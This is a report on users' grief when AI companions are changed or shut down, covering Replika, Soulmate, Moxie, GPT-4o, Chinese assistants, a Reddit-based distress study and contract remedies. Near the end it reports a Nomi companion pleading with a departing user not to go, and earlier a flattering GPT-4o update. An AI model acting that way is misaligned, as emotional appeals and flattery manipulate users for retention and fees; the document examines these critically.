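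The researchers asked about disappointment and frustration first because they worried that people might tick "mourn" when they only meant that they would be annoyed. Participants expected to be about as disappointed to lose their favourite app as to lose their Replika, but they expected to mourn the Replika more. This is good evidence that users distinguish losing a companion from losing a useful product, but weaker evidence of how much they would grieve, since people often misjudge how they will feel about future events.

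### What users wrote before and after

To study real reactions, De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 Reddit posts by 3,784 users from January and February 2023. They treated 3 February as the date of the change, but noted that Luka may have adjusted its filters several times afterwards. Posts rose from about 93 a day before that date to 374 a day after it. Positive posts rose from 24 to 60 a day, and negative posts from 23 to 141.

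To check for a seasonal pattern, the researchers looked at the same weeks of 2022. The share of negative posts fell slightly in those weeks, compared with a rise of 11 percentage points in 2023. The share also fell around a different Replika update in June 2023. The timing strongly suggests that the February events caused the anger and sadness, though the posts don't show how much was due to the removal itself rather than the news about Italy or Luka's silence.

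Two of the researchers read 100 of the posts that a computer program had labelled sad. Of these, 65 explicitly expressed sadness, 60 linked sadness to changes in the user's Replika, and 40 described losing the companion altogether. The program also labelled more posts as joyful after the change, but many of these were jokes, nostalgia or tips for getting round the filter.

Posts containing phrases such as "I want to die" or "I feel alone" rose from 4 to 63. Their share of all posts rose fivefold, from 0.13% to 0.65%, but that is still only about one post in 150. The researchers also read 100 posts related to serious problems such as depression. Only 34 explicitly mentioned a mental health struggle, and 32 of those blamed changes to the companion. One person may have written several posts, and others may have suffered without posting. The figures show that some users were in serious distress,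 but they can't be used to determine what proportion were, or whether anyone developed an illness.

Posts mentioning refunds rose much more, from 3 to 321. Users evidently cared about the money as well as the relationship, and many probably cared about both.

### Identity discontinuity

Removing one feature could feel like losing someone, which De Freitas and colleagues attribute to identity discontinuity. They propose that users track whether a companion is still the same one, much as people do with each other. Earlier psychological research found that people judge whether someone is the same person more by moral character and personality than by memories. If a companion turns cold, its user may conclude that the original has gone and mourn it, even though the name, face and chat history remain.

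Research on dementia gives this idea some support. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* cites a 2021 study by Lewis and Riley of people caring for a spouse with dementia. The carers' sense that the relationship had been broken was associated with poor communication and difficult behaviour, but not significantly with overall cognitive decline. Apparently, someone can forget a great deal and still seem like the same person to their spouse.

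The 2026 article uses these findings to develop a theory, mainly about robots, that users weigh some cues far more heavily than others. A provider could keep nearly all of a companion's data and still lose what made it recognisable, such as the way it responded to affection. The theory would explain the Replika case, but nobody has tested the full theory on people in long relationships with an AI.

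### The experiments

Reddit posts could not establish cause and effect, so De Freitas and colleagues also ran experiments on users of various companion apps. In one, 320 users read that their app had been updated that day. Some read that their companion thought and acted as before, and others that it had lost interest in deep conversation and rejected attempts to spend time together. Half of each group also read that the company let users return to the earlier version. Everyone then rated how much they would mourn the original companion and to what extent they felt it was lost.

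A second experiment, with 302 users, tested whether technical improvements could have the same effect. One group read that the companion now understood emotional language better and stayed on topic. Another read that it could now handle many more conversations and was currently talking to over 8,000 other people and deeply in love with over 600 of them. The idea for the second scenario came from the film *Her*. The average mourning scores, again on a 100-point scale, were as follows.

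| What participants imagined | Mourning |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| No change | 8 |
| No change, with an option to revert | 16 |
| Companion turns cold | 51 |
| Companion turns cold, with an option to revert | 39 |
| **Second experiment** | |
| No change | 14 |
| Better understanding of language | 21 |
| Companion also loves hundreds of others | 40 |

Users mourned when their companion turned cold, even when sex wasn't mentioned. Most participants in the first experiment thought of their companion as a friend, and 77% had no subscription, so the reaction to Replika's change probably wasn't limited to people who had paid for erotic roleplay. In another experiment, users saw the removal of erotic roleplay or a turn to coldness as a greater break in the companion's identity than the loss of facial expressions.

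The evidence that identity discontinuity explains the mourning is weaker. The researchers used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect of coldness on mourning passed through the sense that the original companion had gone. Their estimate was about 31 points, nearly all of the average difference in mourning between the cold and unchanged companions. But participants rated their mourning and their sense that the companion had gone on the same page. Random assignment shows that coldness raised both ratings, but not that one caused the other, and someone who already feels sad may be more likely to agree that the companion is gone.

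In the second experiment, better language skills raised the discontinuity score by 27 points, from 18 to 46, but mourning by only 8. Users can evidently feel that a companion has changed a lot without grieving much. They grieved more when the change also damaged the relationship, as when the companion was in love with hundreds of people, even though they agreed that this companion was technically more capable. Providers therefore can't assume that users will welcome a technical improvement, but they also needn't treat every noticeable change as a loss that users will mourn.

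These results all came from a few sentences about an imaginary update. Participants had not lost anything, and the descriptions drew their attention to changes they might have overlooked in ordinary use. The Reddit posts came from people who had lost something, but who had also chosen to speak up. The central claim is that some users mourn when a provider makes a companion colder. It is believable because the two kinds of evidence have different weaknesses and still agree. *Chatbot attachment issues*, the Harvard Gazette's article on the research (Boles, 2026), likewise says only that "some users respond with grief".

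That grief is not evidence of a disorder. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief Following the Alteration or Loss*, a 2026 systematic review, notes that the available evidence does not establish emotional dependency on AI companions as a clinical condition.

### What the restoration repaired

The option to revert lowered mourning over a cold companion from 51 to 39. The researchers had predicted that it would comfort people who felt that the companion was lost. Their later analysis suggested that it instead made people less likely to see the update as a loss. If that is right, a provider should offer the old version at the same time as the change. Luka offered it seven weeks later, when many users had already concluded that their companion was gone.

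Even when people had the option to go back, mourning was more than twice as high if their companion had changed than if it had not, and the discontinuity score was 70 against 23. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that it is better to avoid such changes. They tested only the effect of knowing that one could go back. No participant actually returned to an old companion, which might have helped far more or might have disappointed people who remembered it differently. The 2024 analysis of Reddit posts doesn't cover actual returns either, because it stops at the end of February, more than three weeks before the restoration.

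Luka did restore erotic roleplay for longstanding users outside Italy. They had asked for this, and a refund could not have provided it. But Luka could not give them back the weeks they had spent without it, or their belief that the companion would never reject them. They now knew that Luka could change the companion overnight, and it could still do so after the restoration.

Restoring sexual content in this way was also hard to reconcile with protecting children. Luka now asked new users for a date of birth, and it told the Italian authority that it was improving how it detected minors from their conversations. But it had restored sexual content only to people who had joined before February, and the authority had found that registration involved no age check at that time.

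## Other shutdowns and persona changes compared

Luka could undo its decision because Replika was still running. Other disruptions were harder to reverse because the provider had closed or permanently withdrawn its companions.

### Soulmate

Some users who left Replika after it removed erotic roleplay moved to Soulmate, a smaller companion app, and lost their new companions within months. Al-Sibai's *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI “Soulmate” App Suddenly Shuts Down* reports that Soulmate's few thousand active users learned in September 2023 that the app would close in a week. The closure followed the sale of the company that owned the app. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found no practical help from the provider, such as a way to export conversations.

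Users made their own arrangements. Hilary Coyote asked her companion, Allur, whether she should recreate it on another app. It told her not to, and she mourned it with a ritual she had made up. Mike Hepp asked his companion, Sam, questions and used the answers to build an imitation on the app Kindroid. In the backstory he wrote, a hurricane had destroyed Soulmate's Florida offices, and he had searched for Sam and found her in Kindroid. He felt that she "really has picked up where we left off".

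Jaime Banks, who studies human-robot relationships at Syracuse University, noticed users discussing the closure online and obtained ethics approval for a study within about 24 hours, according to Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* Do and colleagues say the study drew on written answers from 58 users. Most described the closure as a complex emotional and technological event, often as a literal or metaphorical death, and tried to recreate their companion elsewhere. But a few were merely disappointed, according to Syracuse University, which puts the number surveyed at 60.

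Banks told *Nature* that the people she spoke to knew the chatbot was not a real person. Their grief therefore didn't depend on the illusion that sceptics say underlies such relationships. But the study can't show how common deep grief was among Soulmate's users, because its participants had answered a request on an online forum in the last days of a service they cared about.

### Moxie

Moxie was a robot for children aged five to ten, including neurodivergent children, that told stories, asked questions and learned about its owner. Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) reported on 10 December that its maker, Embodied, was closing. A lead investor had withdrawn from a funding round at the last minute. Embodied told customers in its *Closing FAQs* that it could not give a date but that the robot would probably stop working "within days".

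Embodied offered no refunds, though it said it would try to prioritise people who had bought a Moxie in the previous 30 days if the company or its assets were sold. It gave parents a letter to help them explain the closure to their children. It also pointed out that its terms let it end the service at any time without notice, and described the warning as a courtesy.

Some owners filmed their goodbyes. Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’* describes a video in which a woman told her Moxie that she loved it. The robot said it loved her too and asked whether she wanted to share a special memory before they parted. One of the 72 Americans in *I don't Want You to Die* (2025) thought it "insane" to make a companion robot that more or less simulated death. The study asked them who was responsible for children's distress over the closure. Participants held the company responsible for staying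 solvent and for designing a robot that could keep working without the company, but they expected parents to manage their child's attachment.

The closing FAQ said Moxie could not run without Embodied's servers. Embodied later released OpenMoxie, software that let owners run the robot from their own homes. Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* told owners to install a final update before the servers stopped, by 30 January at the latest, and sent anyone who needed help to a Reddit forum because the company no longer had support staff. OpenMoxie helped families who could set it up. In *Rip Moxie*, Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues (2026) concluded from the company's messages and users' reactions that the lack of a structured ending had shifted the emotional and technical work to parents.

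A new company, Moxie Robots, says it has since acquired the rights and is reactivating existing robots for a subscription of $39 a month. It did not receive Embodied's user data, so a reactivated Moxie will have no record of its time with the child.

### GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed users' access to GPT-4o, the underlying model that many of them had been talking to. ChatGPT itself kept working. Users protested that they had lost a friend or companion. According to Do and colleagues, Huiqian Lai's analysis of the #Keep4o campaign found that some people relied on the model as a tool, while others thought of it as a companion that no other model could replace. Many objected that OpenAI had taken the choice away from them. OpenAI later restored access to GPT-4o, but eventually retired it permanently.

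OpenAI had reason to expect this reaction. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and the company reversed it within days. It acknowledged then that changes to a model's default personality could unsettle or distress people. Even if GPT-4o was not designed as a companion, OpenAI could foresee four months later that removing it would hurt some users. On Lange's argument, a provider that foresees and permits people's use of a model as a companion has at least a weaker duty to those users.

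### Companions lost in China in 2026

On 10 April 2026, five Chinese state agencies issued rules for AI services that simulate human personality, including a ban on inducing emotional dependence. The rules took effect on 15 July, and around that date several large providers closed the features that let users create their own characters. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the closure arrangements.

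Tencent's Yuanbao closed its feature on 30 June and stopped displaying the conversations, after advising users to copy or screenshot them. Alibaba's Qwen also ended access to users' histories when it withdrew the characters in July. ByteDance's Doubao announced in early July that it would close its feature, less than two weeks before the characters stopped replying on the 15th. It said users could still view and save their histories until 15 October.

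Dedicated companion apps kept operating under the same rules. One, Xingye, restricted minors to fewer characters and blocked them at night. ByteDance kept its own companion app, Maoxiang, and Doubao's notice directed users to it. Some users concluded that the law had not required Doubao to close its characters and that ByteDance wanted to move people to a more profitable product. Others replied that Maoxiang had different safeguards and was mainly for roleplay. Yuan and colleagues take neither side and caution that the timing doesn't prove that the rules caused any particular closure. But the rules didn't require one way of withdrawing a companion, so the differences in access to old conversations were at least partly the providers' choice.

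Moving to Maoxiang was difficult. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* reports that the two apps' servers were not connected. A user surnamed Tang, who had used Doubao to develop her own fictional characters, gave up on Maoxiang because it showed advertisements and its AI easily fell out of character. A postgraduate surnamed Li had talked to a companion called Scaramouche for more than five hours a day. She built similar characters on other platforms, but none was close enough to the original.

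The case of another user, surnamed Chen, is more troubling. She modelled a companion on her ex-boyfriend, using recordings of his voice, and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. She became addicted to the chats, which kept her attached to the past. When Doubao closed the feature, she grieved, tried to rebuild the companion on two other services and said she would gladly pay to have the original back. Her grief was real, but it doesn't show that restoring the companion would have been good for her.

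Yuan and colleagues read 89 threads on RedNote, a Chinese social media app, containing 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies, to find out how users judged whether a rebuilt companion was the same one. Some users were satisfied, including one who reported that a transferred companion could still talk naturally about details from their earlier conversations. Others had saved everything and still felt that they were talking to a stranger. A companion might invent events, or use the same loving words without seeming warm. One user compared the move to losing a lover a second time.

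These accounts support the distinction between a record and a relationship. A complete archive made it possible to try rebuilding a companion, but it did not guarantee continuity, because the new service had to be able to use the archive and reply in a familiar manner. When one user said they had no computer to run a companion on, another advised them to save the records now and try later. Volunteers shared export tools and helped strangers sort their conversations, so a user's chances of rebuilding depended partly on finding someone with technical skills.

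Yuan and colleagues did not test the transferred companions, and some commenters may never have had one. They also lost 14 of the 34 posts they had selected, which were no longer public after the closures. The study explains what users meant by continuity, but not how many recovered it.

### The cases side by side

| Case | What changed | Reason | Notice and help | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
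| Replika, 2023 | Erotic roleplay removed | Disputed: safety standards or the Italian order | No notice | Old version restored to existing users after seven weeks |
| Soulmate, 2023 | Service closed | Business decision after a sale | A week's notice, no practical help | Users held memorials or rebuilt companions elsewhere |
| Moxie, 2024–25 | Company and servers closed | Failed funding round | Warning without a date, then software for home use | New company offers paid reactivation without old memories |
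| GPT-4o, from August 2025 | Underlying model withdrawn | Launch of GPT-5 | Access restored later | Final retirement |
| Chinese assistants, 2026 | User-created characters withdrawn | New rules, perhaps also commercial strategy | Varied: Doubao promised three months' access to histories, Qwen none | Users moved or rebuilt companions with mixed results |

Replika was unusual because the provider stayed in business and gave longstanding users back what it had removed. That remedy would not have helped Embodied's users, because the company had no money to keep its servers running. Embodied could still release software, however. Soulmate had time to warn its users but gave them nothing to take with them. What a provider can reasonably do depends on why the disruption happens, but even a failing company may have some way to help.

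### Thirty disruptions

Individual cases can't show which features of a disruption make it worse, so Do and colleagues looked for more cases to compare. They searched for disruptions at 79 apps with at least a million downloads each, and separately for services that had already closed. They found 30 disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. Three of the platforms were general-purpose assistants, and the rest were dedicated companions, including Moxie and three mental health chatbots.

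The collection includes an event only if the provider started it, it affected existing relationships, and official statements or news reports documented it. If users kept any access, there also had to be evidence that they reacted badly. This requirement excludes trivial updates, but also changes that users accepted without complaint, so the collection can't show how often changes to companions upset people.

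Do and colleagues sorted the events into six types by what had changed.

| Type of change | Events | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of a service, persona or model | 11 | Character.AI deleted characters after copyright claims |
| Less interaction, or less of it kept | 7 | Chai tested hiding conversations older than 14 days |
| Narrower limits on what users can say or receive | 5 | ChatGPT sent some emotional conversations to a different model |
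| New or altered underlying model | 4 | The flattering GPT-4o update |
| Loss of one way to reach the companion | 2 | SpicyChat's iPhone app disappeared, but its website remained |
| Removal of a feature | 1 | Replika ended erotic roleplay |

They also recorded why each of the 30 events happened. Fifteen involved safety or regulatory compliance, eleven had commercial or organisational reasons, and five came from product development, with one event counted twice because it had two reasons. The safety category also covers copyright claims, app-store policies and the terms of companies that supply underlying models, so the count does not show that half of the disruptions were meant to protect users.

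The researchers then gave each event a low or high score on four risk factors. They chose factors that a provider could assess before making a change:

- Relational discontinuity (high in 22 events): the change removed or severely restricted something that supported the relationship, such as a particular model or intimate conversation.
- Population vulnerability (9 events): the change directly affected people known to be vulnerable because of their age, health or development.
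- Communication deficit (20 events): the provider did not adequately explain beforehand what would change, for whom and when.
- Transition-support deficit (22 events): the provider gave no concrete help, such as an export tool, a refund, access to the old version or a planned farewell. An apology did not count.

Two researchers independently scored every event and mostly agreed. Their Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.73 to 0.83, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

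Despite this agreement, the scores are imprecise. Soulmate and Moxie both count as having communicated adequately, although Soulmate gave a week's warning and Embodied, Moxie's maker, couldn't say when its robots would stop working. A provider that gave six months' notice would get the same score. OpenMoxie counts as transition support even though some parents would have struggled to install it.

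Relational discontinuity also differs from identity discontinuity, which depends on the user's perception. When Character.AI introduced a new underlying model, PipSqueak 2, users complained that characters no longer behaved as they had. Do and colleagues scored the change low on relational discontinuity because every feature was still available. If Ada's new model answered in earnest paragraphs instead of dry jokes, that change would probably score low too, whatever her user felt. Experiments by De Freitas and colleagues suggest that a change in manner alone can make people mourn, so a provider using this checklist could overlook an important risk.

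### How the researchers measured distress

Do and colleagues could measure reactions to the 19 of the 30 events that had a clear start date and enough activity on Reddit. They collected 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 forums devoted to the platforms, covering the 90 days before each event and the 14 days after it began. They used computer programs to label each post or comment for signs of anxiety, stress, depression, suicidal thoughts or loneliness, then calculated the daily share that showed each sign. They used a word list to score how positive and emotionally intense any grief-related language was.

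The researchers then used an interrupted time series, a method that estimates how a trend would have continued without some event and compares this with what happened. A simple before-and-after comparison would mistake a trend that had already begun for an effect of the event. For each kind of expression, the expected level was:

$$\eta_{it} = \alpha_{p(i)} + \alpha_i + \beta_i t + \mathbf{x}_{it}^{\top}\boldsymbol{\lambda}_i + D_{it}\theta_i + D_{it}t_{it}^{+}\psi_i$$

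Here *i* is the event and *t* is the day, with day 0 as the start of the disruption. The two α terms are the usual level on the platform and an adjustment for the particular event. β<sub>i</sub>t is the existing trend. The **x** term accounts for changes in three unrelated forums, about films, mental health and the voice assistant Alexa. If Reddit as a whole became more anxious that week, for example because of bad news, this term should keep the increase from being attributed to the companion.

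D is 0 before the disruption and 1 from day 0 onwards, so the last two terms apply only from day 0. θ<sub>i</sub> is the immediate jump. ψ<sub>i</sub> is the change in the daily trend, and it is multiplied by t<sup>+</sup>, the number of days since the disruption. If anxious posts jumped on the first day and then gradually subsided, θ<sub>i</sub> would be positive and ψ<sub>i</sub> negative.

The model estimated all 19 events together, so those with little data borrowed some information from the others. It also related the size of each jump to the risk factors:

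$$\theta_i \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\theta_0 + \mathbf{s}_i^{\top}\boldsymbol{\gamma},\ \sigma_\theta^2\right)$$

θ<sub>0</sub> is the expected jump for an event with an average risk profile, **s**<sub>i</sub> contains the event's four scores, and **γ** is how much difference each factor makes when the other three stay the same. The variance σ<sub>θ</sub><sup>2</sup> allows for differences between events that the risk factors don't explain.

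### What happened after a disruption

The main estimates are below. The figures for the risk factors compare the immediate jump after high-scoring events with the jump after low-scoring ones.

| Expression | Change in odds | Does the 95% interval cross zero? |
|---|---|---|
| **Event with an average risk profile** | | |
| Suicidal expression | +11.5% | Yes |
| Anxiety | +10.1% | No |
| Stress | +5.8% | No |
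| **Extra effect where relationship features were removed or restricted** | | |
| Suicidal expression | +45.6% | No |
| Loneliness | +35.2% | No |
| Stress | +12.3% | Yes |
| Depression | +9.7% | Yes |
| **Extra effect where the provider gave no transition support** | | |
| Loneliness | +49.2% | No |
| Depression | +7.7% | Yes |

These percentages are changes in odds, which are easy to misread. Suppose the programs normally label 1% of posts as suicidal, which is odds of 1 to 99, or about 0.0101. Raising those odds by 11.5% gives about 0.0113, or a share of about 1.11%. In a forum with 10,000 posts, labelled posts would rise from 100 to about 111. By the same calculation, the 45.6% figure means that if there were 100 labelled posts after an event that did not remove relationship features, there would be about 145 after an otherwise similar event that did.

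The 95% interval is the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value under the model. For suicidal expression after an average event, it runs from about a 1% fall in the odds to about a 25% rise. A rise is much more likely than a fall, but there may have been no change. The lower ends of the intervals for anxiety and stress are just above zero.

Do and colleagues chose which effects to report using a test that limited the expected share with the wrong sign to 5%, so some reported effects have intervals that cross zero. This is a legitimate way to select results from a large set of comparisons, but it tests the direction of an effect, not its size. The best-supported findings about risk factors are therefore that suicidal expression and loneliness rose more when users lost a relationship feature, and that loneliness rose more when users got no help.

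The results for grief are weaker. Grief-related language became more emotionally intense after an average event, and it was more positive where relationship features had been removed, but both intervals include zero. The more positive language seems odd for a greater loss. Users may have been posting fond memories, as some did after Replika's change, or the result may be due to chance.

Neither poor communication nor a vulnerable population had a clear effect on the immediate jump. With only 19 events, the study could easily miss a real effect, so this result doesn't show that warnings are useless. The model also uses one start date per event, without separating the announcement from the change itself. When a provider gives notice, some users will grieve as soon as they read it, and their distress may be included in the model's baseline for the period before the disruption. An experiment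 by Kim and colleagues, which Do and colleagues cite, found that people felt less loss when they had been warned that an immersive AI interaction would end.

Some of the effects faded quickly. Where users had no transition support, the extra loneliness shrank by 3.8% a day, so on these estimates it would have disappeared after about ten days. Users may have recovered or found another companion, or the loneliest may have stopped posting. Forum-wide data aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. The data also end 14 days after each disruption began, so they can't show whether anyone was still grieving a month later.

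### Why Reddit posts are not diagnoses

Do and colleagues measured language in public forums, which they say readers should not treat as a measure of individuals' mental health. They didn't follow the same people over time. If a disruption drew distressed users to a forum they rarely visited, the share of anxious posts would rise even if nobody there had become more anxious. Forum members are also probably more attached to their companions than other users are.

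The programs can also misclassify posts. Researchers trained the one for suicidal expression on a general Reddit forum for people considering suicide, and earlier tests found the programs for symptoms to be about 90% accurate on average. That accuracy can still produce many false alarms when the posts being sought are rare. If 100 posts in 10,000 were truly suicidal, a program with 90% accuracy on every kind of post would correctly flag 90 of them but wrongly flag 990 others. Such a program may be especially likely to mislabel posts on companion forums after a shutdown, when users write about death and killing but mean the companion.

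Suicidal language still deserves attention when it appears. The fivefold rise in the share of despairing posts about Replika in February 2023 was far larger than the 11.5% rise in odds across these events. The two studies' measures aren't directly comparable, but Replika's users probably reacted more strongly than most. A provider planning to remove intimacy without warning has good reason to prepare for a reaction on that scale, but shouldn't expect one from an ordinary update.

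## Contract claims and compensation for emotional loss

To get compensation for a disruption, a user usually has to show that the provider broke a legally enforceable promise. She also needs a court or arbitrator who will hear the case, and a type of loss that the law compensates. Most companion users probably couldn't show that the provider broke such a promise, so their claims would fail before a court or arbitrator considered their grief.

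### What the terms of service promise

A user normally accepts a provider's terms of service by signing up, whether or not she reads them. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), a legal analysis of what AI companies can forbid, calls the requirements for a valid contract of this kind minimal. It adds that a company's right to refuse users does not justify every condition it imposes on those it accepts, so a court may refuse to enforce particular clauses.

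The larger problem for users is that providers promise very little. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines the terms of six general assistants, including ChatGPT and Claude, as they stood in November 2025. None of the companies clearly described the features a customer would get, and none gave any assurance of stability or quality, even to paying customers. All six promised 30 days' notice of changes to the terms but kept the right to change the service without notice. Vera's contract with Anthropic therefore probably contains no promise about Theodore's manner or memory.

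OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover users outside Europe, are more generous when a service closes. They promise "advance notice and a refund for any prepaid, unused Services" if OpenAI discontinues its services. But they define the services as products such as ChatGPT and don't mention particular models. When OpenAI retires a model but keeps ChatGPT running, as it did with GPT-4o, it can argue that it has not discontinued its services.

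Character.AI's terms give the company more freedom. Terms.Law's *Score Breakdown by Category* (2026), an automated review of those terms, quotes a clause that lets the company end a user's access "without prior notice" and immediately delete the account and its files. Users own the characters they create and the text those characters generate, but Character.AI accepts no responsibility for storing any of it. A user could therefore have no contractual right to a copy of a three-year conversation, even if they own all of its text.

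eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, records Replika's slogan as "Always here to listen and talk", and Replika's App Store page says its companion "remembers what matters to you" and "shows up when it counts". Yet Replika's *Refund Policy* rules out refunds for "any remaining time left on your active subscription", because Replika treats the content as used once the customer has access. In 2026 Replika launched what it calls the first full rebuild of its platform. A subscriber who disliked her companion afterwards could not get the rest of her fee back under this policy, though Apple and Google handle refunds for purchases through their stores.

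Companies often describe their companion apps inaccurately. In November 2025, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues worked through five popular apps, from registration to cancelling a subscription (*Playing Games with My Heart*, 2026). They recorded 87 instances of an app hiding, delaying or distorting information that users needed, including claims that a character had "infinite" memory. Replika accounted for 26 of these. A false description can support a legal claim even if the contract terms contain no promises.

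A provider's right to make changes also has limits. American courts read a duty of good faith into every contract, which can prevent a company from using its discretion to deprive customers of what they paid for. If a provider sold annual plans by promoting a feature it had already decided to remove, customers would have a good argument that it breached this duty. Their argument would be much weaker if the provider decided to remove the feature a month after the sale for safety reasons, because courts rarely use good faith to override a right that the contract expressly grants.

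### Liability caps and arbitration

Even if a user can prove a breach, the terms limit what she can recover. OpenAI caps its total liability at $100 or the amount the user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater, and excludes indirect and consequential losses. According to Terms.Law, Character.AI has a similar cap and also bars claims filed more than a year after they arise. Both limits may be unenforceable in some places.

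Both companies also require arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the dispute instead of a judge or jury. Before starting, a Character.AI user must send the company a notice by certified mail and spend 60 days trying to negotiate. Neither company allows class actions, in which one case covers many customers. This matters because few lawyers would take a case over one customer's $64 loss, but some would take 50,000 such cases together.

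Users can opt out of arbitration, but generally only within 30 days of first agreeing to the terms. Few people will be attached to a companion by then, and someone who still uses a chatbot for practical tasks, such as counting calories, has little reason to prepare for a lawsuit over losing it.

Users of both services can still sue in small claims court, where people can usually represent themselves at low cost. This is probably the most realistic route for an individual user, provided the company is still solvent.

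### Could a court enforce "always here"?

As the terms promise so little, a user might rely on something the company said elsewhere. Promissory estoppel allows a court to enforce a promise because someone reasonably relied on it, even if the promise was not part of a contract. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American law, sets out four elements:

1. The company made a promise.
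2. It should reasonably have expected the promise to lead the user to do something, or to refrain from doing something.
3. The promise did have that effect.
4. The court can avoid injustice only by enforcing the promise.

The court can limit the remedy, for example by awarding the money the user wasted instead of everything the company promised. English courts are stricter and generally accept promissory estoppel only as a defence, so a user in London could not base a claim on it alone.

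"Always here to listen and talk" would probably fail on the first element. Courts treat vague enthusiasm in advertisements as "puffery", which they don't expect reasonable customers to take literally. The word "always" is also ambiguous. Replika advertises that its companion is "available 24/7", so a court might take the slogan to mean that the companion will answer at any hour, not that it will still exist in ten years. Nomi, a rival app, advertises that its users will feel "truly valued and loved", but a judge would have difficulty determining when the company had broken that promise.

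Eugenia Kuyda's assurance that Replika's 2023 upgrade would take nothing away is a better candidate, because it was specific. A user who bought an annual plan because of the assurance and lost erotic roleplay days later could point to the purchase as a definite act of reliance. A user who already had a lifetime subscription would find reliance harder to show. She might say that she would otherwise have looked for another companion, but she would have to prove it.

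The company would point to its terms of service. American courts usually reject promissory estoppel when a valid contract covers the same subject, and a clause reserving the right to change the service arguably does. OpenAI's terms also contain an "entire agreement" clause, which replaces "any prior or contemporaneous agreements" with the written terms. That wording would not cover an assurance the company gave after the user signed up, at least until she accepted a new version of the terms.

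A provider could therefore violate its moral duty not to raise false expectations for years without making a promise that a court would enforce.

### When the chatbot makes the promise

AI companions make promises more freely than their providers do. If a companion tells its user that it will still be there next year, the provider may be held responsible for that statement. The best-known decision on a company's responsibility for its chatbot's words is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

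After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's support chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue. Moffatt bought flights to Toronto and back and applied in time, but the airline refused. Its policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, excluded requests made after the journey.

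The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it had negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, thought this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt received C$650.88, the difference between the fares paid and the bereavement fares, plus interest and fees.

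This reasoning suits a law that protects users without granting AI legal personhood. Air Canada was responsible for the chatbot's statement because the chatbot was not a person who could be. If Ada were a legal person, her provider might argue that the user should sue her instead.

The decision carries little weight as a precedent, however. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list for private-law academics, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem only superficially. Air Canada also failed to produce the contract terms it wanted to rely on. In an exchange that included Daly, an academic wondered whether those terms contained an entire agreement clause, and whether such a clause would be enforceable against a consumer in Canada. A companion provider would presumably submit its terms as evidence. OpenAI's terms state that users "will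 not rely on output as a sole source of truth".

The claim also depends on the kind of statement. Suppose Ada's user asks before renewing whether the annual plan includes voice calls. Ada says yes and the user pays, but the plan does not include them. This is almost exactly Moffatt's case. If the user instead asks whether Ada will still love her at Christmas, a court would probably treat the answer as part of a fiction the user had chosen to take part in. The answer is also about the future, and misrepresentation usually requires a false statement about existing facts.

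Some messages fall between these examples. When Rauh and colleagues told a companion on Nomi that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app, its reply included "Wait, please don't go!" and a statement that it would miss them deeply. They caution that this was a single message, not a systematic test. The message contained no promise and no false information about the subscription. But if a user renewed because of such a message, the company would have earned a fee through an emotional appeal that its software generated. Laws against unfair commercial practices fit this situation better than the law of misrepresentation.

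### What a broken promise is worth

*The Reliance Interest in Contract Damages* (1936), by the American legal scholars Lon Fuller and William Perdue, distinguishes three interests that a court may protect when someone breaks a promise. The restitution interest is in getting back what the other party gained. The reliance interest is in returning to the position one was in before relying on the promise. The expectation interest is in reaching the position one would have been in if the other party had kept the promise.

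Suppose a user bought an annual companion subscription for $69.96 on 1 January 2023, and on 3 February the provider removed a feature it had contractually promised for the whole year. She had used 33 days, which left 332. The fee for those days was:

$$69.96 \times \frac{332}{365} \approx 63.63$$

The three interests would lead to different awards.

| Interest | What she could claim | Possible amount |
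|---|---|---|
| Restitution | The fee the provider kept for the remaining days | About $64 |
| Reliance | Money she spent because of the promise, minus the value she received | About $64, plus perhaps $20 for virtual clothes she no longer wants |
| Expectation | The value of the promised service for the remaining days, minus the value of what she still has | About $110 if an equivalent service costs $10 a month and her present one is now worthless to her |

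These amounts assume that the remaining service had no value. If the app still worked and the missing feature accounted for half of what she had paid for, a court might award only $32 of the unused fee. The expectation figure also omits the loss of continuity, because it is based on the market price of a substitute service. A rival service at $10 a month might offer the same features, but it would not include her companion.

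Her emotional loss is not in the table. In principle, it belongs to the expectation interest, because she would not be grieving if the provider had kept its promise. It might also belong to the reliance interest, in which Fuller and Perdue included opportunities a person gave up. Someone who spent three years with a companion instead of dating may have given up a great deal. But nobody could say with confidence what would have happened otherwise, and she presumably enjoyed much of that time.

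Fuller and Perdue thought courts had the strongest reason to order restitution, because one party has gained what the other has lost. But companion users would recover very little this way. Most use free versions and have no fee to recover. Under a $100 cap, a subscriber who recovered $64 in restitution could recover at most $36 for all other losses.

### When courts compensate distress

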